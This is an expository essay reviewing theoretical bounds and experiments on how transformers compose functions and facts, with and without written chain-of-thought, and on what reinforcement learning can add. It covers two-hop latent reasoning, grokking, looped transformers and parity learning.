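In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) treat a list of n numbers between 1 and n as a table for a function f. With the list 3, 1, 4, 2, for example, f(1) = 3 and f(3) = 4. The task is to start at 1 and apply f t times. A one-layer network can do this in t tokens by writing f(1), then f(f(1)), and so on. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for any number of attention heads, a one-layer network needs at least t tokens if the list is long enough. Their proof assumes hard attention, in which each head reads a single position.

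Extra layers help a transformer compose functions, but only up to a point. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved limits on composition in a single attention layer and suggested that deeper networks might have the same weakness. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, confirmed this for a task that applies L functions in a row. A network with L layers can't do the task in one pass unless its width grows polynomially with the length of the input. A much smaller network can do it with one more layer, or with only one layer if it writes L intermediate results. Unlike the results about TC⁰, these results don't depend on an unproven assumption.

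It says very little about networks of realistic size, though. The theorem rules out networks in which

$$H \cdot d \cdot p \leq n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where H is the number of heads, d is their dimension, and p is the number of bits per number. For two layers and an input of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. Every real network is larger than that.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that if the number of tokens in a chain grows more slowly than the input, the answer can be settled by fixing some of the input symbols and leaving a large share of them free. This is possible when the task is to check whether a row of bits contains a 0, since a single 0 settles it. With parity, one unknown bit leaves the answer open, so the chain has to grow at least in proportion to the input. The same lower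 bound holds for multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether one point in a graph is reachable from another. For any regular language, the network needs either no chain at all or one that grows at least linearly.

These proofs also assume hard attention, but heads in real models can average over many positions, and some designs with softmax attention can express parity in a single pass. The bounds therefore don't transfer directly to real models. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits and found that a chain with only every second or third partial result still worked. Shortening the chain by a constant factor is compatible with its length growing linearly with the number of bits. RL could therefore still merge a few written steps into one, which a later section examines.

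### What trained models do without the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to predict how trained models behave. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow (TC⁰) circuit can reach on it. Running a transformer a fixed number of times is also a shallow computation, so training can't raise its accuracy above the ceiling.

Their main test is the cup problem restricted to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. For long random lists the ceiling is 1/60, the same as guessing. This assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem. Small transformers that learned to write out every step reached 100% accuracy on lists of up to 128 instructions. Replacing the finished chain with filler or random tokens reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from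 guessing.

The result was the same after RL. The networks first learned to write the chain, then were trained with GRPO or one of two similar algorithms, with a reward only for the final answer. On lists of 32 instructions, they scored 71 to 80% with their chain and at most 1.9% without it. On a problem like this, RL can raise accuracy only by changing what the model writes.

That supports composition through text. It is not evidence for the selection-only claim, because a model writes the results of its steps as well as its choices. RL could make the model better at looking up the next arrangement, and the theorem would still hold.

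The theorem also helps explain Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's finding that meaningless filler can replace written steps on some tasks. Filler gives the network more positions to work with in parallel, but no intermediate results to build on. It can therefore help with problems that are easy to split into parallel parts, but it doesn't help with the cup problem.

Something similar applies to the experiments in which shuffling the sentences of a finished chain hardly changed accuracy. Once the chain is complete, the model needs only one more pass to produce the answer, so a shallow computation must be able to read the answer off the chain. He and colleagues shuffled the sentences in chains by four open reasoning models on standard mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as deleting the chain. The pattern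 was the same in models trained with GRPO, even when the reward was random. The ceiling of these benchmarks is unknown, so the theory gives no exact numbers to compare with these results.

These results don't show that short compositions need text. Without a chain, the networks trained by He and colleagues could follow about 8 instructions with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight, though it helped that their training supplied the correct arrangement at every position. Still, a large model with dozens of layers has plenty of depth for a composition like func_15(func_16('aab')), and the theorems don't rule out computing it in a single pass.

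### From "can be expressed" to "RL need only select"

The limits in this theory apply to every setting of the weights, and therefore to every trained model, while the positive results show only that some suitable setting exists. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own work and add that how well transformers can learn to use intermediate steps is a separate question.

The positive results do support the claim. If a model's weights already contain the table for the cups and a reliable way to fetch the next instruction, the model needs no new mechanism to go from three instructions to three thousand. The same holds for any problem in P, given the right step to repeat. So an improvement on longer problems after RL doesn't by itself show that RL has built a new mechanism.

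Getting from there to the selection-only claim takes a longer argument:

1. Some setting of the weights solves the problem by writing intermediate steps.
2. The base model's weights can already carry out every step the solution needs.
3. The base model writes a complete correct solution often enough for RL to reward it.
4. RL then makes the right choices more likely and leaves execution as it was.

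The theorems establish only the first of these statements. The others are about a particular model and a particular training run.

**Training may not find the right weights even when they exist.** One of He and colleagues' tasks uses a different set of 60 operations, which a shallow circuit can combine perfectly, so the ceiling is 100%. Their networks without a chain learned only the part that counting can solve and guessed the rest, reaching 25% on long lists.

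The researchers also trained networks to write only every k-th arrangement, and all of them stayed at chance. Yet four layers are almost certainly enough to combine two instructions in one pass, since the four-layer networks with more help in training could follow about 30. A later section discusses why training finds some procedures more easily than others.

**Large pretrained models can lack a skill that is easy to express.** He et al. described the 60-state problem in words to Qwen3 models, as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt listed the result of each rotation from every orientation, so the models only had to look up one entry after another. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. With more than eight, no model tested scored above 7.5%.

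If every rotation is one step and errors are independent, 62% and 29% correspond to about 89% and 86% accuracy per step. We can't tell from these figures whether the model misread the table, which would be an execution error, or lost its place in the list, which would be a selection error. Newer models may also do much better. Still, Qwen3-32B, a capable model trained on a great deal of reasoning, did not solve this problem perfectly, even though some transformer could in theory.

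**A model can have a universal mechanism and still fail to use it well.** *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a pretrained model has the kind of step the theorems describe. It uses a single prompt to make Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 follow the rules of a Lag system, a simple machine that reads a few symbols at a time and adds new ones to the end of the text. This particular Lag system can simulate any computer program. The model applied all 2,027 rules correctly with its weights unchanged. Checking each rule once was enough because decoding was deterministic and each step depends on only a few symbols. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) repeats the result with a Llama 4 model and 1,857 rules.

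In one sense, this settles the weak form of the claim for these two models, because any computation is a sequence of steps that their weights can already carry out. But by the same reasoning, neither model would ever have to learn algebra or Python, since someone could write a program for each and have the model execute it one rule at a time. If every possible ability counts as something the model already has, the claim can't distinguish RL that draws out existing skills from RL that teaches new ones.

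The proof in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) makes the problem easy to see. It shows that one fixed transformer can compute anything computable, provided that the prompt contains a description of the right program and the context window is long enough. All the knowledge of how to solve the problem is in the prompt. (It can also be very slow. According to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), each step of the simulated machine costs a number of tokens that grows with the memory it uses. And the result depends on the definitions, since *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) argues that a single transformer is not universal if its precision is fixed throughout, including in the calculation of positions.)

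**The rule for the next step can be stored in the weights or in the text.** In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a machine that sorts a list and a machine that multiplies two numbers could use the same attention heads to keep track of the tape. They differ in δ, the rule that determines what to write and which state to enter next, and δ is in the weights. If RL teaches a model a new method of multiplying in this construction, it has changed the weights that hold δ. In the universal construction, δ stays the same and the method is in the text.

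A reasoning model isn't given a program for solving an olympiad problem in practice, so it has to produce the plan itself. Whatever generates the plan must be in the weights, either from pretraining or from RL, and the theorems are compatible with both. They also don't separate δ into selection and execution, because a single lookup gives both the result of the current step and the state that determines the next one.

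**The model has to produce a solution before RL can reward it.** Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model executes each step perfectly once it has chosen it. A base model that chooses correctly half the time at each step writes a complete solution about once in a thousand attempts. If it chooses correctly only a tenth of the time, that falls to about once in ten billion, which leaves RL with nothing to reward, even though the weights can express the solution equally well in both cases. RL might still succeed by starting with shorter problems, but experiments have to test that.

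**Execution may improve too.** In the theorems every step is exact, whereas a real model's small errors add up over a long chain. If RL made each table lookup more reliable, the model could go from almost always failing a problem to often solving it. The selection-only claim would then be false, because RL would have changed execution. But RL would not have built a new mechanism, since the table and the way of reading it were already there.

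## What does composition inside a single forward pass require of the weights?

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model needs to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Each of these facts is called a hop, and Texas is the bridge between them. If the model writes "Texas" first, that word becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. The weights the model uses to answer "What is the capital of Texas?" can then produce "Austin" here too, whichever layers they are in.

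Now suppose the model has to answer in a single forward pass. Its layers run in a fixed order, so the position of each fact matters. If the fact about Dallas is in layer 10 and the fact about Texas is in layer 20, layer 10 can produce a representation of Texas and layer 20 can use it to look up Austin. But if the fact about Texas is in layer 5, the pass has already gone through that layer before layer 10 produces Texas, so the model can't combine the two facts even though both are stored in its weights.

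*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, three would be in the right order one time in six, and four one time in 24.

Moving facts to different layers doesn't solve this in general, because the same fact can be needed as either the first or the second hop. The capital of Texas is the second hop in the Dallas question, but the first in "Which river runs through the capital of Texas?" To answer both reliably, the model needs access to the fact both early and late in the computation. That requires either two copies of the fact or some way to send the bridge back to the early layers. The weights also have to preserve "capital of" until the bridge is ready, and the later layers have to be able to read the bridge as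 an internal state rather than a word. Writing the bridge as text requires its own cycle of choosing and fetching, but the model can then use one copy of each fact for every role.

### A second copy of the facts

The best evidence for the second copy comes from a small network. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities and on two-hop questions with their final answers. Yao, Ren and colleagues later used much the same design to study written bridges.

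The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it had never scored above 9.2% on new two-hop questions, so it had mostly memorised the answers. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on new questions was close to 100%. This long-delayed generalisation is called grokking.

The researchers then traced how the finished network finds an answer. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge, while the second relation stays at its own position in the text. The later layers look up the second fact. The link from the bridge to the final answer was very weak at the start of grokking and grew much stronger during it, which suggests that training built the second hop in the upper layers.

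Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting what the weights have to store. One of their runs had 7.2 two-hop questions for each fact that could appear in them. Memorising everything means storing the 40,000 facts and about 274,000 answers, or roughly 314,000 items. A network that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and so favours the solution that stores fewer items. Consistent with this, grokking was faster with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio of two-hop questions to facts, but not with more data at the same ratio.

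The explanation also predicts where the network should fail. Training pushes the network to store a fact in the upper layers only if the fact appears as a second hop. The network never learned to combine the 5% of facts held back from two-hop training questions, as in the answers-only training of Yao, Ren and colleagues. It still worked out the bridge correctly for these facts, but the later layers did not contain the second fact.

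Wang and colleagues then made the first four layers and the last four share one set of weights, so that anything stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half. This network did learn to combine the held-back facts, though much more slowly than the others. This strongly supports the second-copy argument, because the failure went away once the network no longer needed a second copy.

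A network needs the second copy only when one lookup depends on the result of another. The researchers also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. Neither age depends on the other, so a network can look both up in the same layers and compare them later. The networks handled held-back facts correctly without weight sharing.

A follow-up, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), disputes part of the account of grokking. It finds that networks already follow the same path on familiar kinds of question before they grok, and it describes grokking as fitting memorised facts into an existing structure. It also finds that a network can grok without using the two-hop circuit and can have the circuit without grokking. These findings change the account of when and why the circuit forms, but the problem of the layers remains, since the same paper describes later layers that have not learned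 to use the bridge as an input.

### Do pretrained models work this way?

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same sequence in six models from the Llama and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A model might get this right just by associating the song with Yoko Ono, so they removed any question that a model could answer with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

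They then copied internal states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity a state represents. At the last word of "the performer of Imagine", the model named the bridge in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly. On questions the 40-layer Llama 2 13B got right, the bridge first appeared there at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer first appeared at layer 16.9, at the end of the original prompt. So these models also seem to do the hops in order, at least some of the time.

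When a model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge tended to appear later. In Llama 3 8B, the average layer rose from 8.9 to 11.9, but two of the six models showed no delay. Biran and colleagues tested whether the hop had come too late by copying an internal state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and rerunning the rest of the pass. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

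That is an upper limit on how much the method could help, because the researchers counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. Still, it shows that the weights often contained what was needed, but in layers the pass had already gone through. Writing the bridge down has a similar effect, because the word "Lennon" enters the next pass at the first layer.

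To rule out memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step written out. They then tested the models on the two-hop question for the remaining 243 pairs.

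All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test when they could write the bridge. When they couldn't, they scored at chance. The two open models assigned the right answer no higher probability than answers shuffled at random between questions.

This is what the second-copy argument predicts, since the models had seen the 243 pairs only as single facts. But in the next experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts using only its lower layers and on the second facts using only the layers above those, which should have put every pair in the right order. Accuracy without a written bridge still stayed close to chance. The test is imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, but order alone doesn't seem to be enough.

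Balesni and colleagues suggest the problem is how the network represents the bridge. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce an internal state that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from the word "Hay" in the text. Neither task makes that internal state usable as a starting point for the second lookup. A second copy of the fact would then have to accept a different kind of input. Writing out the intermediate step avoids this mismatch because the output becomes an ordinary word before the model uses it again.

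To help, the researchers added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. It may also have failed because the training data put too little pressure on it to build a general circuit. The data had only 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact, compared with 7.2 in the run by Wang and colleagues.

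Results were better when one of the facts was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, and it knew the real fact about 65% of the time when asked for it alone. Since the link between the person and the language was new, the model can't have memorised the answers. They don't know why this works when two invented facts fail. Facts about well-known languages may have appeared in many contexts during pretraining, sometimes as second hops, and so already been stored in a usable form in later layers.

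So latent composition does happen in pretrained models. Balesni and colleagues also describe a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and others, which found real two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts that go straight to the answer. All of these models are now old, and larger ones may combine facts more reliably. In Balesni and colleagues' comparison of frontier models of the time, the gap between answers with written reasoning and immediate answers may have been shrinking with scale.

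### The cost of more hops

If two hops need two suitably placed lookups, four hops need four. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training that takes. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on facts about 500 people with 20 kinds of relation, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and on questions with two, three or four hops. The model always had to answer immediately.

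With 20,000 two-hop questions in training, the model scored 99.9% on new ones. On three-hop questions, it scored 2.5% with the same number in training, 4.9% with 100,000, and 94.6% with 200,000. Learning four hops took 2 million questions, and with 1 million the model scored 6.3%.

The model needs so many training examples mostly because there are so many possible combinations. Every extra hop multiplies the possible questions by 20, from 40,000 for two hops to 16 million for four. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples, even though each question still combined four facts. Teaching the shorter questions first also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000.

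In the trained four-hop model, the first bridge mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones further up. Yao, Du and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L has to satisfy

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where k is the number of hops, p the bits per number, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads. The questions name all the relations before the person. By the time the model reads the person's name, everything it has worked out about the relations has to reach the last few positions through the attention heads, which can carry only so many bits. If there are more possible chains of relations than those bits can distinguish, the model must confuse some of them. The proof assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the person.

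Like the theorems in the previous section, the bound is far too loose to constrain real networks. At GPT-2's width of 768, with 12 heads and 16 bits per number, it requires a second layer only above about 1.2 million hops. The experiments are much better evidence that the hops use up layers in practice.

The model needs no additional lookup circuits to solve the same four-hop question in writing, because each line is a one-hop question. It still has to choose the right lines to write.

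### When the rule is in the prompt

Latent composition can also use facts supplied in the prompt. When Balesni and colleagues put the invented facts there, mixed with ten unrelated pairs, Llama 3 8B could combine them without fine-tuning and without writing the bridge. Attention can read both facts directly, so neither has to be stored in a particular layer. The weights still have to connect the facts, and researchers have worked out how one small network does this.

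In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a transformer with two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer. Each prompt defines some symbols as colours and gives one example of each function. For example, it might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and state that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The function S therefore outputs the colour of its second symbol, then the first, then the second again. Given "A S B", the network should answer "blue red blue". It has to translate the symbols into colours and reorder them without first writing out the colours in their original order.

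The network does this by tracking positions. In "B S D", B is the first token and D the third, so attention heads label the colours in "pink blue pink" with 3, 1, 3. Other heads do the same for the question "A S B", labelling red with 1 because A is first and blue with 3 because B is third. The network then goes through the example's labels from left to right and, for each one, outputs the question's colour with the same label, so 3, 1, 3 gives blue, red, blue.

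The same heads handle every function of this kind. Linear probes on the network's internal states identified the function no better than chance, so the network seems to have no separate representation of S to look up. The network reached 94% accuracy on 2,000 new prompts. When the researchers swapped the position labels of A and B inside the network, the main output head switched its attention to the other colour, and accuracy fell to 76%. Other heads do similar work, which is probably why the swap didn't change more answers. A somewhat larger network trained the same way developed a similar circuit.

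Tang and colleagues show that composing without written intermediate steps doesn't always require the weights to store anything twice. Training still had to build a circuit for it, and that circuit is narrow. Moving the function symbol to the front, as in "S A B", reduced accuracy to chance. The circuit also wouldn't be enough for func_15(func_16('aab')), where the rules are in the weights and the prompt contains no example to copy from. The later layers would need a version of func_15's rule that works on an internal representation of 'ab'.

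### Repeating the same layers

An ordinary transformer needs a second copy because it uses each layer only once per pass. A looped transformer feeds its layers' output back into the first layer and runs them all again before it outputs a token. In the second round, the bridge can reach the same weights that stored the first fact. Wang and colleagues' network with shared halves was a looped transformer with two rounds.

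Another design, Coconut, feeds the network's last internal state back in where the next token would go. Both designs reuse their weights, so one copy of a mechanism can be enough even when the intermediate result isn't written in the text, unlike in ordinary models. They still have to learn to produce internal states that they can use as inputs, whereas a written token is always a usable input.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares these designs with written steps. It represents a problem as a graph in which each node is a small computation and the arrows show which results it needs. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent nodes. A transformer that writes its steps can compute one node per token, so it needs about as many tokens as the graph has nodes. A looped transformer can compute all the nodes at the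 same depth at once, so the number of rounds it needs is only about the graph's depth.

If the cup puzzle from the previous section has 64 instructions, combining neighbouring instructions in pairs takes 63 combinations but only six rounds. In a plain chain like Dallas, Texas, Austin, each step needs the result of the one before, so the graph's depth equals its size and looping saves nothing.

In this construction, if the most complicated node needs m parameters and the graph has s nodes, the written version uses on the order of m parameters, while the latent version uses on the order of m × s because it has to process many nodes in parallel. These counts are sufficient, but a cleverer latent design might need fewer parameters. The difference is consistent with the two-hop experiments, where the written route reuses one mechanism and the latent route needs several.

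Xu and Sato also compare what the two routes can do in the same number of steps. TCᵏ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same gates as TC⁰ when the depth may grow like (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ rounds, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of written tokens, chain of thought can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. So about log n rounds are enough for the cup puzzle, while a chain of thought with log n tokens can solve no more than a single pass can. The result assumes that these classes really differ, that each number has about log n bits, that the network's width can grow polynomially with the input, and that there can be a different network for every input length.

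Their experiments fit the theory. The table shows percentage accuracy on four tasks, the first of which is the same kind of puzzle as the cups.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 operations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding a path in a graph | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
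| Edit distance between strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On the first task, six loops were enough, as the calculation for the cups suggests. A loop takes more computation than a token, because each loop recomputes every position in the text, while a new token can reuse stored results from earlier ones. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take a similar amount of time on modern hardware, which handles many calculations in parallel well.

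Besides storage, written steps let a model make random choices, because it samples each token from its probabilities. Some counting problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy certain logical formulas, have a fast random method that gets close to the right number with high probability, but no known fast method without randomness. If randomness is necessary for some problems of this kind, chain of thought with polynomially many steps can approximate answers that latent reasoning can't. This result depends on Xu and Sato's definition of latent reasoning as deterministic until the model writes part of its answer. For chains of thought without randomness, they cite a 2025 proof by Saunshi and others that a looped transformer can do the same computation in the same number of steps.

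A mechanism can therefore be reused without text. The claim that RL needs no new mechanism relies on text because ordinary transformers have no other way to bring an intermediate result back to the first layer.

### The same answer from different mechanisms

Suppose a model usually gets the Dallas question wrong before a round of training and right afterwards. Several different changes could produce the same correct answer. The model may have learned to write "Texas" first, perhaps with no change to its facts or the weights that retrieve them. It may have gained a copy of the Texas fact in its later layers, or a circuit that lets those layers read the bridge. Or it may have memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals have the answer Austin, as Wang and colleagues' network did with its training questions before it grokked.

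Testing a model on combinations it has never seen rules out memorised answers, and Biran and colleagues' filters catch many shortcuts. But a model can answer new combinations either by writing the bridge or by using a general latent circuit, so success doesn't show which mechanism training added. Reading the text helps distinguish the two, though the experiments on decorative steps showed that a written bridge doesn't prove the model used it.

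A more direct test is to change one fact. A developer could teach a model only that the capital of Texas is now Houston. If the model writes "Texas" and then looks up the capital, it should answer Houston. But when it has to answer without writing "Texas" first, it might still say Austin if its later layers hold a separate copy of the old fact.

Balesni and colleagues' experiment with Russ and Hay is close to this test. After learning the new facts one at a time, the models could usually name the birth city of Russ's spouse if they wrote "Hay" first, but with the same weights they could only guess if they didn't. For those facts, fine-tuning had given the weights enough to compose the answer in writing, but not enough to compose it without writing the intermediate step.

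## Why might training find composition through text more easily?

Suppose a network has to learn a rule from examples. Each example is a row of 64 bits followed by an answer. The answer is 1 if the row has an odd number of 1s in a certain 32 of the 64 positions, and 0 otherwise. These are the same 32 positions in every example, but the examples don't mark which ones they are.

This is the parity problem from earlier sections with the relevant bits hidden. Some transformers can express parity in a single pass, so suitable weights exist, but training has to find them. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 positions from 64. Even a network that uses 31 correct positions and one wrong one does no better than chance, because its answer is right only when the wrong bit equals the missing one, which happens half the time.

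Gradient training works by making small changes that reduce the average error. Here almost no small change reduces it. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use a 2017 bound by Shalev-Shwartz and others to make this precise:

$$\text{Var} \leq \frac{F^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

The left side measures how much the gradient differs from one candidate rule to another, F is an upper bound on how sensitive the network's output is to its weights, and |H| is the number of candidate rules. With 10¹⁸ rules, the gradient is nearly the same whichever rule is correct, so a tiny numerical error can hide the difference.

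The examples contain enough information to find the hidden positions. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find them from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits, so the obstacle is specific to learning from averaged gradients.

### Writing the partial parities

The training examples can also include intermediate results. Each example splits the 32 hidden positions into pairs and gives the parity of each pair, then combines those results in pairs, and so on. This gives 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 results, the last of which is the answer.

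For the first result, the network only has to find the right pair of positions among the 2,016 possible pairs from 64 positions. The last step can also use the 30 earlier results, but it still has only 4,371 possible pairs. Suppose a pair scores +1 for each example where its parity matches the written result and −1 for each example where it doesn't. Over 100,000 examples, the right pair scores 100,000, while a wrong pair typically scores within a few hundred of zero. The gradient therefore favours the right pair from the start.

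In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) were the first to prove that intermediate results can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. They analysed a simple recurrent network learning to compute the parity of an unknown half of its d input bits. The number of gradient updates needed grows exponentially with d, but only polynomially if the network is given the partial parities. They extended the positive result to every problem in P by using the gate values of a circuit that solves the problem as the intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can learn some of these problems in polynomial time without the intermediate results.

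They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It failed to learn the 32-bit version from answers alone in over 2 million steps, but learned it easily with the partial parities. However, the exponential lower bound applies only to gradient descent on the full average error. A model trained on random batches can learn parity efficiently if it starts from specially constructed weights.

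Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, using slightly more than d² examples. With teacher forcing, where the network receives the correct earlier results at each step during training, one gradient update is enough. If the network uses its own earlier results instead, it needs log₂ k updates for k hidden bits (five for 32 bits), as long as a filter switches off later steps until the earlier ones work. Both versions still compare every intermediate result with the correct one.

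In Kim and Suzuki's network, the feedforward block computes the parity of two bits from the start, and training changes only which positions the network reads. This bears on the selection-only claim because the network already has the primitive and has to learn only selection. When they trained it on final answers alone, with 32 hidden bits out of 64, its accuracy still stayed at chance, because the final answer gave no usable information about which inputs to choose. This isn't a direct test of RL, since the network passed gradients back through a chain of numbers instead of sampling text and receiving rewards.

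### One chain, many examples

A language model uses the same weights for every token, so a chain of T tokens contains T examples of the same function. An answer on its own is the result of applying that function T times, so it gives only indirect evidence about the function.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much training on full chains reduces the number of examples needed. Let T be the number of tokens in the chain, and let D be the VC dimension of the set of functions the model could be using, a standard measure of how flexible the set is. With only final answers to train on, the number of examples needed grows like D × T, and for some sets no slower growth is possible. With full chains, it grows like D × log T. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, the length multiplies the number of examples by 1,000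 in the first case and by about 10 in the second.

Training on full chains doesn't always reduce the amount of data needed. If there are finitely many possible functions, a number of examples on the order of the logarithm of their number is enough with either full chains or answers alone, however long the chain. The reduction in computation can matter much more. Joshi and colleagues studied functions that produce each new bit by taking a weighted vote of the last d bits. A learner given full chains can find suitable weights in polynomial time with linear programming, but no polynomial-time method exists for a learner given only answers if, as is commonly assumed, shallow circuits are hard to learn. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) continues this work by studying whether a long chain is any harder to learn than a single token.

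All of these results concern learning from correct chains that someone else supplies. They help explain why pretraining and supervised fine-tuning might teach a model to compose through text before it can compose latently, but they don't show that RL can improve selection without changing execution.

### Four tasks with and without written steps

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on tasks that need different amounts of work. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 made-up entities. The training data included single facts about all the entities, but its questions that combined facts used only 90% of the entities. The test questions used the other 10%.

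The table shows percentage accuracy on the test questions after up to 200,000 training steps. Sorting answers get partial credit for each entity in the right place.

| Task | Answer-only training | Training with written steps | Accuracy of the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of 3 | 91 | 96 | 95 |
| Sort 3 entities | 18 | 92 | 99 |
| Sort 4 entities | 4 | 83 | 98 |
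| Follow 2 relations in a row | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the entity that meets 2 conditions | 0 | 1 | 93 |
| Find the entity that meets 3 conditions | 0 | 7 | 84 |

Written steps helped most with following relations, where each lookup depends on the one before. The answer-only network never generalised to the held-out entities, much like the two-hop networks in the previous section, which had no second copy of the held-back facts. The network with written steps generalised within 3,000 training steps. Comparing entities hardly required written steps, which fits the earlier result on comparing ages.

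The last two rows show that writing out the steps isn't enough if one step is still too hard. The networks could often list the entities that met each condition, but couldn't find the one that appeared in every list. Pengmei and colleagues tried several formats for the steps without success, so it's unclear whether a finer breakdown would have helped.

Written steps didn't remove grokking either. On sorting, accuracy reached half its final level only after about 55,000 training steps for three entities and 118,000 for five, even with the largest amount of training data. On both sorting and comparison, the networks also went through a phase where they gave correct answers after incorrect written steps, because they had learned a shortcut before they learned to follow the procedure. A reward for the final answer would reinforce those faulty chains too. The study used one size of network and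 artificial facts, so pretrained models may behave differently.

### What the training data has to contain

The supervised results all assume complete, correct chains. Most text on the internet doesn't contain such chains, so a language model has to get its steps from another source.

Training may find composition through text more easily because the model learns the steps separately. *Why think step by step?* (2023) attributes the benefit of reasoning to the local structure of experience. People mostly observe things that are close together in time and space, and training text likewise tends to mention related things together. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may have seen few texts that link those two descriptions directly, but many texts say that Paris is the capital of France, and others describe the climate of Paris. By writing "Paris" first, the model can use two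 connections it has learned well instead of one it has learned badly.

This is closest to the idea behind the selection-only claim, because no single document has to contain the whole solution. It only requires each step to appear in the data and neighbouring steps to share something the model can write down, such as "Paris". The model still has to choose Paris as the intermediate step.

The other possibility is that complete worked solutions are in the data, but rare.

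### When worked solutions are rare

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this second case in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained transformers on the parity of a row of bits, typically 50 bits long. A fraction p of the examples included the running parity after every bit, and the rest contained only the answer.

When p = 0.25, the network learned the long format well but couldn't learn to compute the answer directly, so in the short format it guessed. It used each format about as often as the training data did, so when it sampled its answers, it was right in about 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5% of cases. But when it always took the most likely next token, it scored no better than chance.

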